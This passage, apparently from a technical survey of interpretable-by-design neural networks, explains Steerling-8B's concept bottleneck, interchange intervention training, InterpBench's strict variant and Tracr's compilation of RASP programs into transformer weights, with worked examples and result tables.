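Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model learned for it. The second part, $\hat{u}$, has the same form but covers 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

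The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + r_y, \qquad a_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k}, \quad b_y = W_y \cdot \hat{u}, \quad r_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ are the output layer's weights for that token.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$. The named concept "cooking" has the direction $(2, 0)$ and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes $(1.8, 0)$. An unnamed concept with the direction $(1, 1)$ and an activation of 0.5 contributes $(0.5, 0.5)$. The residual is then $(0.7, 0.5)$. If the weights for the word "oven" are $(1, 2)$, its logit is

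$$1.8 + 1.5 + 1.7 = 5$$

with the three terms coming from cooking, the unnamed concept and the residual.

This split would be exact whatever activations the module produced. If the activation for "cooking" were only 0.1, that concept would contribute 0.2 and the residual 3.3, and the logit would still be 5. Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that the three parts always add up to $h$. Unlike a strict bottleneck, the module therefore doesn't limit what reaches the output layer when the model runs normally. How much the concepts contribute to the prediction depends on training.

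### Training the module

Three losses are added to the usual one for predicting tokens. The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels. Since a label covers a whole chunk, training first computes the probability that the concept appears at one or more of the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three tokens, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 0.84$.

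A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correct named concepts don't capture, which shrinks the residual. An independence loss penalizes correlations between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. This second loss detects only linear relationships, which Madsen and colleagues consider the right test because the output layer is linear. In pretraining, the two losses update only the unnamed part of the module, so they don't train the layers beneath the module.

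Training also randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10 percent in the main run and 30 percent later, to discourage the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training often replaces the predicted named concepts with the correct ones. In a test model with 1.5 billion parameters, this replacement strongly affected how well the tokens that each concept's direction favors matched the concept's name. Mistral's average rating of the match reached about 3.7 out of 5 when training kept using the correct concepts half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when training phased them out early. The finished model has no correct labels to use, so the researchers also phased them out for Steerling-8B, but only in a final stage of 150 billion tokens.

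### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure the module's share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|}$$

where $a_y$, $b_y$ and $r_y$ are the amounts that the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual add to the logit.

In the "oven" example, this is $3.3/5 = 66$ percent, but only 36 percent comes from the named concept. For Steerling-8B, the average is 87.6 percent, rising to 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions. The published figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that a designer specified.

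The score can also rise without the named concepts playing a larger role. To save memory, Steerling-8B stores the directions of its unnamed concepts in compressed form. In a smaller test model, removing this compression raised the score from about 80 to 90 percent, while the named concepts matched their names as well as before. Contributions that cancel each other also count in full. If the named concepts add 6 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the logit is 2 and the score is 92 percent.

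Named topics are also too coarse to determine most tokens. A passage about addition has the same concept labels whether the next token is a 7 or an 8, so the information that distinguishes them must come through the unnamed concepts, the residual, or the exact activations of the named concepts. The last of these would be leakage.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But training the smaller test model without a residual lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from about 36 to 31 percent, so Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. Even without it, predictions can still pass through 101,196 unnamed concepts.

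People have to interpret those concepts after training, much as they do with the circuits in sparse models. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them by finding the tokens that each direction promotes most. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that the company's chief executive revised in 2026, gives as examples British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. Shani notes that researchers have not yet extended stability tests, such as retraining from a different random start, to concept bottlenecks. Such tests would be especially useful for the unnamed concepts, because nothing fixes their meaning in advance.

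### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out what the module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token predictors and models that fill in masked tokens, each with and without the concept module. The underlying transformers had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each of four compute budgets per family, the researchers estimated which model size gave the lowest loss. They then fitted two power laws,

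$$P^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_P}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

where $C$ is the compute, $P^*$ the best size and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss at that size. The table gives the exponents with 90 percent intervals.

| Family | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
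| Masked-token | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) |
| Masked-token with concepts | 0.686 (no interval given) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss of the next-token models by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model and does not add a penalty that grows with scale.

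They also describe a bias that makes this hard to confirm. Models of every size used the same concept library, so the module accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. This effect could hide a modest penalty that grows with scale. The term "fixed offset" can also mislead, because two power laws with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart.

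The experiments cover a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" the paper describes. The target compute budgets for the fitted runs differ by a factor of about 50, or 31 for the concept models alone. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. A more flexible formula, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't isolate the module's effect on the loss. Measuring that effect would require a model of the same size, trained in the same way without the module.

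The benchmark comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of the concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues chose six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. It beat Llama 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but the other four scored between 60.0 and 67.3. Its average was about 11 percent lower than the six-model average of 57.8. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, while the three best of five comparison models scored between 51.7 and 55.4.

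Some of this gap comes from problems unrelated to the concept module. The main training run included little mathematics and code, and masked so much text near the end that the model's general knowledge suffered. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 29.8 percent at the end of that run and 46.4 percent after the final stage.

### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also tracked the concept loss, the independence loss, the module's share of predictions, and Mistral's rating of how well concept directions match their names. All four improved with compute in the small models. The table covers masked-token models with concepts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that a fitted curve explains, and each prediction in the table comes from extending that curve to Steerling-8B.

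| Measure | $R^2$, compute only | Prediction | $R^2$, size and data | Prediction | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Module's share | 0.50 | 91.5% | 0.88 | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Match with names (1 to 5) | 0.64 | 3.87 | 0.93 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The curves that treat model size and data separately fit much better. They also show that no single way of dividing compute between model size and training data is best for every measure. Larger models mainly improve the first two measures, and more training data mainly improves the match with names.

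The paper highlights that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from the looser fit. The closer fit predicted a much lower loss than the model achieved. Instruction training then raised the loss from 1.55 to 2.86, so the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more in the version people would use as an assistant.

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module detects concepts, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, the labeling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $8.3/33{,}732$, would have a loss of about 0.0023. The company's detection score of 96.2 percent is better evidence. It is the probability that the module gives a higher activation to a random example with a concept than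 to a random example without it.

The match with names depends heavily on one language model, Mistral, which wrote the tags and names and did the rating. None of the four measures tests for leakage within a named unit.

### Steering with a concept's direction

In the bottlenecks of the previous section, a person corrects a concept by changing its value. Steerling-8B's main steering method instead adds the concept's direction $K_c$ to the hidden states at masked positions, from a chosen layer onward, so that later layers can respond to it. To test the method, Madsen and colleagues generated short texts for 72 random concepts. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

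| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the same version of the model. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text read much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength, because training had not included such additions.

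The researchers therefore added four short phases to the final stage of training, in which they inserted concept directions. The model learned to activate the matching concept unit and to favor words typical of the concept. In a comparison over 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Even so, steering the finished model earned about the same combined score as describing the concept in the prompt had earned with the earlier version.

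Steering can also suppress a concept. Subtracting its direction at the output layer lowers the logits of related words, but raises those of words that point the opposite way. When the concept was academic publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore lower only the logits that the concept would have raised, and also push the hidden states away from its direction. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a larger reduction than from fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but doesn't describe the test. Unlike deleting a module after gradient routing, suppression leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model still contains whatever knowledge produced the harmful outputs.

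*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), an outside study, was less favorable. It examined Steerling-8B, where a user can replace concept activations with chosen values, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. It concluded that such interventions cannot correct a language model's errors, even when the model's internal representations are nearly perfect. The study predates the August paper on Steerling-8B, and it describes the concept library as medical, although most of the concepts concern other subjects.

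### The layers beneath the labels

simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this. If someone changes a named activation and leaves the other two parts alone, the logits change by exactly the amount that the formula gives. But that change comes after all 32 layers have run, so it can alter which word the model picks without altering the computation that led up to it.

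Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a logit. They don't claim that the whole model is understandable. When Steerling-8B adds two numbers, a named concept for arithmetic may help raise the logits of digits in general, but the addition happens in the layers underneath, where no component has an assigned subtask.

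## Training on swapped internal states to match a causal model

Steerling-8B's named concepts come after its last layer, but interchange intervention training can assign subtasks to components deeper inside a network. The designer writes a small program that computes the answer, matches each of its intermediate values to a component of the network, and trains the network on swaps. Each swap replaces one component's activations with those it has for another input, and the network is trained to give the answer the program gives when the matching intermediate value is swapped in the same way.

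### When a program describes a network

This program is called a causal model. For the digit network from the first section, it has three variables: the left digit $L$, the right digit $R$ and the sum $L + R$. An alignment $\Pi$ matches each intermediate variable with a component of the network. For example, $\Pi(L)$ could be the ten left-digit units.

An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input $b$ but replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on a source input $s$. Let $C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the causal model's output when the variable $V$ is replaced this way, and let $N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output when the corresponding component $\Pi(V)$ is replaced. In the first section's example, the base shows a 3 and a 5, and the source has a 7 on the left, so the causal model outputs 7 + 5 = 12 after the left digit is swapped.

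Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call the causal model a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap:

$$C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s$$

Here $\kappa$ turns the network's scores into an answer, for example by picking the one with the highest score. Since $b$ and $s$ can be the same input, the network must also answer correctly when the swap changes nothing. The condition covers swaps of one variable at a time, not simultaneous swaps of $L$ and $R$.

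Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close a network comes to this. With $n$ possible inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big]$$

The digit network has 100 combinations of digits, so each variable has 10,000 pairs of base and source. Different images of the same digits add many more, so researchers usually test a random sample. In a tenth of the swaps of $L$, the source has the same left digit as the base, so a network that ignored the component could still score 10 percent. The score is also stronger evidence when the designer has fixed the alignment beforehand, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) fitted flexible non-linear alignments even to a network with random weights.

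### From a test to a training signal

Researchers first used swaps to analyze finished networks. Geiger and colleagues turned the same test into a training method:

1. The causal model runs on the base with one variable taken from the source. Its output becomes the target.
2. The network runs on the source, and the procedure records the activations of the aligned component.
3. The network runs on the base with the recorded activations in that component.
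4. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the target.

Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(C_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary loss for a single example. Designers can add this to the usual loss on correct answers.

The gradient moves backward from the output and splits at the swapped component. One part follows the copied activations into the network's run on the source, and the rest passes through the other units into the run on the base. A single swap can therefore update the weights below the component through both runs. If the digit network answers 10 instead of 12, the update changes how it encodes both the 7 from the source and the 5 from the base.

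Whereas a concept bottleneck trains a unit to output 1 for a red wing, this loss lets a component use any code, as long as copying its activations has the right effect. A person who wants to change the left digit to an 8 therefore can't enter the number directly and has to copy the activations from an image that shows an 8.

### Six failed swaps in a correct network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units and its output are

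$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

and it answers "true" if $y$ is above zero.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All four answers are correct. In the causal model, $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first unit gives the causal model two true values, so the answer should be "true". The network combines 0.45 from the source with 0.50 from the base, which gives $y = -0.05$, so it answers "false". No single input produces this pair of activations, so training on correct answers alone would never expose the fault.

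There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network fails 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is $26/32 = 81.25$ percent. This figure is misleadingly high because the right answer is "false" in 24 of the swaps. The network fails 6 of the 8 swaps in which the right answer is "true".

A single training step on the swap above fixes all six. Through the source path, it raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012, and through the base path, it raises the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512. It also changes the constant from −1 to −0.9488 and the two output weights from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap now gives

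$$1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13$$

The two weights of 0.05 stay the same because the inputs they multiply are both 0 in this swap. Each unit therefore still depends slightly on the other input, even though every swap succeeds. So a perfect score doesn't prove that a component carries only its assigned value.

### Digits that point to other digits

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, the network sees four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the digit the network must name: 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images leave out certain digits at each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, so the test includes combinations the network has not seen.

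The researchers divided an early layer of an image classifier into quadrants and assigned each one the digit in the same quadrant of the image. During training, they also swapped activations between positions, for example by copying those for a digit from the top-left quadrant to the top-right one. They compared this with two other ways of using the causal model. One trained small classifiers, along with the network's own weights, to read each digit from its quadrant. The other, data augmentation, moved the digit images between positions and used the causal model to label the results.

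| Training | Correct test answers | Successful test swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Labels for the intermediate digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| All swaps, plus labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Labels train each quadrant to carry its digit, which is the weakest grade of success described in the first section, but they don't train the later layers to use a 2 at the top right. Swaps between positions do, because the training images include many 2s at the top left, and their internal states can be copied to the top right. If swaps stay within one position, a source image can supply only digits that already appear at the top right in training.

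Data augmentation also solved most of the problem, so much of the improvement probably comes from the knowledge that a digit means the same thing in every position. Swapping internal states improved on augmentation by only about three percentage points. Even the ordinary network passed 88.8 percent of swaps on training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to its convolutions, which keep information from each part of an image in place.

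### Commands and sentences

In the second task, an agent on a grid receives a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and the network must output the sequence of moves. The causal model extracts the target's size, color and shape, finds the target, and computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. The researchers split the 75 numbers the network computed at the noun into three blocks of 25, one for each property. They assigned each distance to one half of a later list of 100 numbers.

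Each test held out something different: commands about yellow squares, commands about small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of more than 10 moves. The table gives the share of move sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Yellow squares | Small cylinders | South-west targets | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
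| Labels for intermediate values | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Swaps | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Training with both swaps and labels worked best, but the resulting network's swaps still succeeded only 11.8 percent of the time on unfamiliar directions and 8.5 percent on unfamiliar lengths. Learning the right intermediate values for familiar routes evidently doesn't ensure that the network can use them to produce unfamiliar routes.

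In the third task, the network must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Geiger and colleagues assigned this relation to the activations above the first sentence's verb in BERT, a 12-layer language model. When they used activations in layer 6 or later, BERT's answers were almost always correct, and its outputs after swaps almost always matched the causal model's.

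On this task, data augmentation produced nearly perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy. The network solved the problem without using the assigned component as the causal model requires. This test can't rule out that the network computed the same relation somewhere else.

The results depend on where in the network the designer places each variable. Assigning the verb-phrase relation to the first few layers of BERT made its answers worse. In the image task, the method failed when the researchers used layers closer to the output, or quadrants that weren't directly above their images. The choice of input pairs also matters. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases and aimed for half of the swaps to change the answer.

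### What a loss of zero proves

If the swap loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This is because no term in the sum can be negative, so each must be zero, and a term is zero only if the network and the causal model agree on that swap.

The guarantee covers only the pairs in the sum. In practice, these come from a dataset, so even zero training loss would guarantee nothing about new inputs. In the digit task, the network trained on swaps within the same position passed 99.5 percent of the training swaps but only 16.9 percent of the test swaps.

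The usual classification loss also never quite reaches zero, because that would require the network to give the right answer a probability of exactly 1. A network can match the causal model without reaching zero loss. The AND network still has a positive loss after its update, but it passes all 32 possible swaps. For larger networks, researchers have to rely on the accuracy in a sample of swaps.

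### Parts of the network with no assignment

Interchange intervention training swaps only the aligned components, so it doesn't test what the rest of the network contributes. Suppose that a network should compute $3x + 2$, and that the designer assigns the value $3x$ to one of its three middle units. The other two units could hold $x$ and $-x$:

$$y = 3x + x - x + 2$$

Swapping the assigned unit always gives the right answer because the other two units cancel each other out. But swapping or disabling just one of those two makes the answer wrong, so the network depends on units that have no role in the causal model. In the terms of the first section, training has made the network use the component, but the component is not exclusive.

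Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, added a penalty for this, and called the result strict interchange intervention training. If $U$ is a component with no assignment and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

The answer must therefore stay the same when $U$ takes its activations from any other input. In the example, the units holding $x$ and $-x$ would both violate this requirement, and training would push them toward a constant value. The full method combines this loss with the swap loss and the ordinary loss on correct answers.

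### Jobs for randomly chosen attention heads

Gupta and colleagues used the strict method to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers whose known circuits make it possible to test circuit-finding software. Of these, 85 follow short programs in RASP, a language for transformer-like operations. The compiler Tracr had first turned these programs into transformers. The remaining model identifies which person in a sentence receives something, following a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in GPT-2.

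For each attention head in a compiled program, the researchers picked a random head in the same layer of a new network and trained it to do the same job. This is close to what a designer would want, since they chose each head's location before training its function. They trained the 16 main models until all swaps succeeded on validation data, for both assigned and unassigned components. Most models took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

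When they repeated the training without the strict loss, several unassigned components still affected the answer, in some cases strongly. With the strict loss, swapping an unassigned component changed at most 9 percent of the answers in any main model, and almost none in most of them. Swapping any assigned component changed every answer in 11 of the 17 models (the 16 main ones and the GPT-2 circuit). Replacing one component at a time with its average showed a similar difference between assigned and unassigned components.

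In one model, however, some unassigned components changed every answer when set to zero. The strict loss allows this because a component can contribute a constant. If an unassigned unit always supplies the 2 in $3x + 2$, swapping its value between inputs doesn't change the answer, but setting it to zero makes the answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues consider this kind of ablation unreliable, though they concede that the circuits may not be entirely true. Ablating all unassigned components together also greatly reduced accuracy in some models, mainly those that output numbers instead of classes.

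The benchmark helped compare search programs by showing a clear difference between two methods that had seemed about equally good on circuits people had identified by hand. But each network is tiny and carries out a single algorithm, so different algorithms don't compete for the same components.

Extending the collection has proved difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more programs, then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it behaved like its program on new inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one didn't compile in time. Some of the failures might have passed with better tuning, since Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the weight of the strict loss for each task and found that some tasks were sensitive to the random start. Tan and colleagues also excluded one InterpBench model because the released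 version was defective, and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others, so the benchmark is less varied than the number of models suggests.

### A diabetes simulator as the causal model

In some fields, experts have already written a causal model. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that tracks 13 quantities, such as blood glucose and liver insulin. They built a network with a module for each quantity and connected the modules as the simulator's variables are connected. The network had to predict a patient's blood glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The patients were also simulated, with 160 for training and 30 for the final test.

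The simulator works through many small time steps, but the network makes a single prediction. Compressing the steps into one created two loops, including one between glucose in the blood and glucose in other tissue, so Esponera and Cinà removed the terms that caused them. With this simplified causal model, training on swaps gave lower average errors than ordinary training at all four times. However, the results overlapped, and there were too few patients for a significance test.

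None of the four network designs improved on every measure when the loops were left in. The best network had a mean squared error of 1,340 at 60 minutes, while two earlier methods had errors of about 500, although they were tested on fewer patients.

The swap loss never reached zero, but a designer can split it by module to see which components have learned their subtasks least well. The modules for glucose in the blood, in other tissue and under the skin had the highest losses.

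Esponera and Cinà also warn that if the causal model is wrong, training will teach the network the error. This happened to a mild degree when they simplified their own model by removing the loops. The change altered the simulated glucose levels, though not enough to be clinically unsafe, so the network learned to follow a less realistic account of the body.

### Language models

Researchers have mostly used swaps to teach language models narrow skills. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) applied them to T5 and ByT5, two families of Google language models. Models like T5 process text in pieces of several letters, and the training aimed to make them represent the individual letters. As in the digit task, the method swaps activations between variables of the same type, so a letter can move from one position to another. Accuracy on the validation data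 exceeded 95 percent.

A related method has worked in language models with one and two billion parameters. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation, the report often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information, which the researchers call causal bypass.

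They then overwrote the neuron with random values during training and required the model to report the inserted value. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation, $v$ the inserted value and $\hat{a}$ the report. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,v}\Big[\ell\big(\hat{a}(x \mid a \leftarrow v),\; v\big)\Big]$$

The reports now followed the inserted values much more closely and became more accurate on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. This supports the central idea of swap training, that a network may answer correctly without using the intended component until training changes that component directly.

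Tang and colleagues didn't need a program to label their interventions, because the correct report is the inserted number. The neuron kept its existing function instead of being assigned a new one, and the rest of the model learned to read it. This ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training, and with a fixed amount of data, a model could learn to report only about ten neurons or two layers.

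### Someone has to write the causal model

In most cases, the right answer after a swap is not so obvious. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that interchange intervention training depends on the researcher to supply the causal model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that use swaps to analyze trained networks. Determining the right answer after each swap requires a full algorithm, so these methods are limited to tasks for which someone can write one.

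The causal model can leave a lot out. In the digit task, it contained no method for recognizing handwriting, because the dataset already gave the value of each digit. In the sentence task, it included only one intermediate value. But it must determine the correct output after a swap, and this requirement can be hard to satisfy. Suppose a designer wants one component of a language model to represent tone, and copies that component's activations while the model reads a joke into its run on a letter of condolence. Many continuations would be reasonable, and no known program can compute how likely each next word should be.

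One way around this is to use another neural network as the causal model, since it produces an output for any swap. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) did this to explain the decisions of an already trained classifier, such as one that judges whether a meme is offensive. They trained a system with about 450 million parameters, in which a language model writes an explanation and a copy of the classifier's last layers predicts the decision from it. At each step, they swapped the values of a random fifth of the neurons in both the copy and the original, and trained the copy to respond in the same way. In most cases, this helped the system match the classifier's decisions.

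The original classifier was trained in the ordinary way, so nobody chose what its neurons compute. Matching them one by one gives each neuron in the copy a definite function, but nobody picked that function and people may not be able to describe it.

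## Compiling programs into weights and training from there

Swap training uses a causal model only to supply the right answers. If a designer can write the whole subtask as a program, a compiler can compute the component's weights directly, so the component works without any training. Joining the component to a network that learns everything else from data is harder.

### A programming language for transformers

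*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language in which each operation matches something a transformer can do. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. Programs start from the variables `tokens`, which holds the text, and `indices`, which numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

RASP operations that treat each token separately, such as checking whether it is an "x", correspond to MLP blocks. To move information between tokens, a program uses `select` to mark the tokens that each token should read from, then `aggregate` to average a variable over the marked tokens. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

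The code for a task therefore shows how many layers and heads are enough to do it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight small tasks, and the best run reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on all but one. The trained networks didn't always use the programmer's method, though. Transformers with one layer fewer than the sorting program requires still sorted with 99 percent accuracy, apparently by counting how often each symbol of the small alphabet occurred.

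### Compiling three lines of code

RASP's first version could draw the layout of a transformer but didn't produce its weights. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tracr*, does. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". With simpler variable names, the program is:

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
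share_x = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Tracr works out which steps depend on which and lists every value each variable can take. It then builds an MLP block or attention head for each step and places it in a layer after the steps it needs. Finally, it gives each variable its own channels in the residual stream and fills in the weights.

The compiled model has two layers. The first MLP block carries out the first line of the program by reading the channel for "this token is an x" and writing 1 or 0 to the channel for `is_x`. The attention head in the second layer carries out the other two lines. Its query and key come from the position channels, and its value comes from `is_x`. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP block do nothing and are there only because every layer must have both.

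| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first MLP block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens that the head averages over | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `share_x`, from the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head normally spreads its attention unevenly, so Tracr makes the scores extreme. A selected token scores 100 and an unselected one 0. A special token at the start of the text scores 50, so the head attends to it only if nothing else is selected. At the "c", three tokens have a score of 100, and each receives a weight of

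$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

The head therefore outputs $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$.

Counting takes one more step because a head can only average. To count $w$ selected tokens, the head also attends to the start token, which has a value of 1 while all other tokens have a value of 0. The head outputs $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP block converts this to $w$. With three selected tokens, the head outputs 1/4, and the block computes $1/0.25 - 1 = 3$.

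### Wide, sparse and easy to read

This tiny model needs 14 channels in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, with one for each possible token, one for each position, and one that is always 1. The other two hold the results of the computation. Tracr gives most variables a separate channel for every value they can have, and it reserves these channels in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. An MLP block that combines two such variables works as a lookup table with an entry for every pair of values.

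Compiled models are therefore wide, and most of their weights are zero because each component reads only the few channels its step needs. Trained networks instead pack many features into overlapping directions. They also attend to tokens to varying degrees and output probabilities, whereas RASP programs either select a token or don't and return one definite answer. Lindner and colleagues left out the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply before each block.

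To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues squeezed their $D$ channels into a smaller number $d$. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, which translates between the two sizes whenever a component reads from or writes to the stream. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ compares the two models' final outputs, and $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ before and after compression.

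The "x" program still worked with 6 channels instead of 14. With 8 channels, the compressed model dropped the information about "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. It kept mostly separate directions for the important variables, but the directions for positions overlapped.

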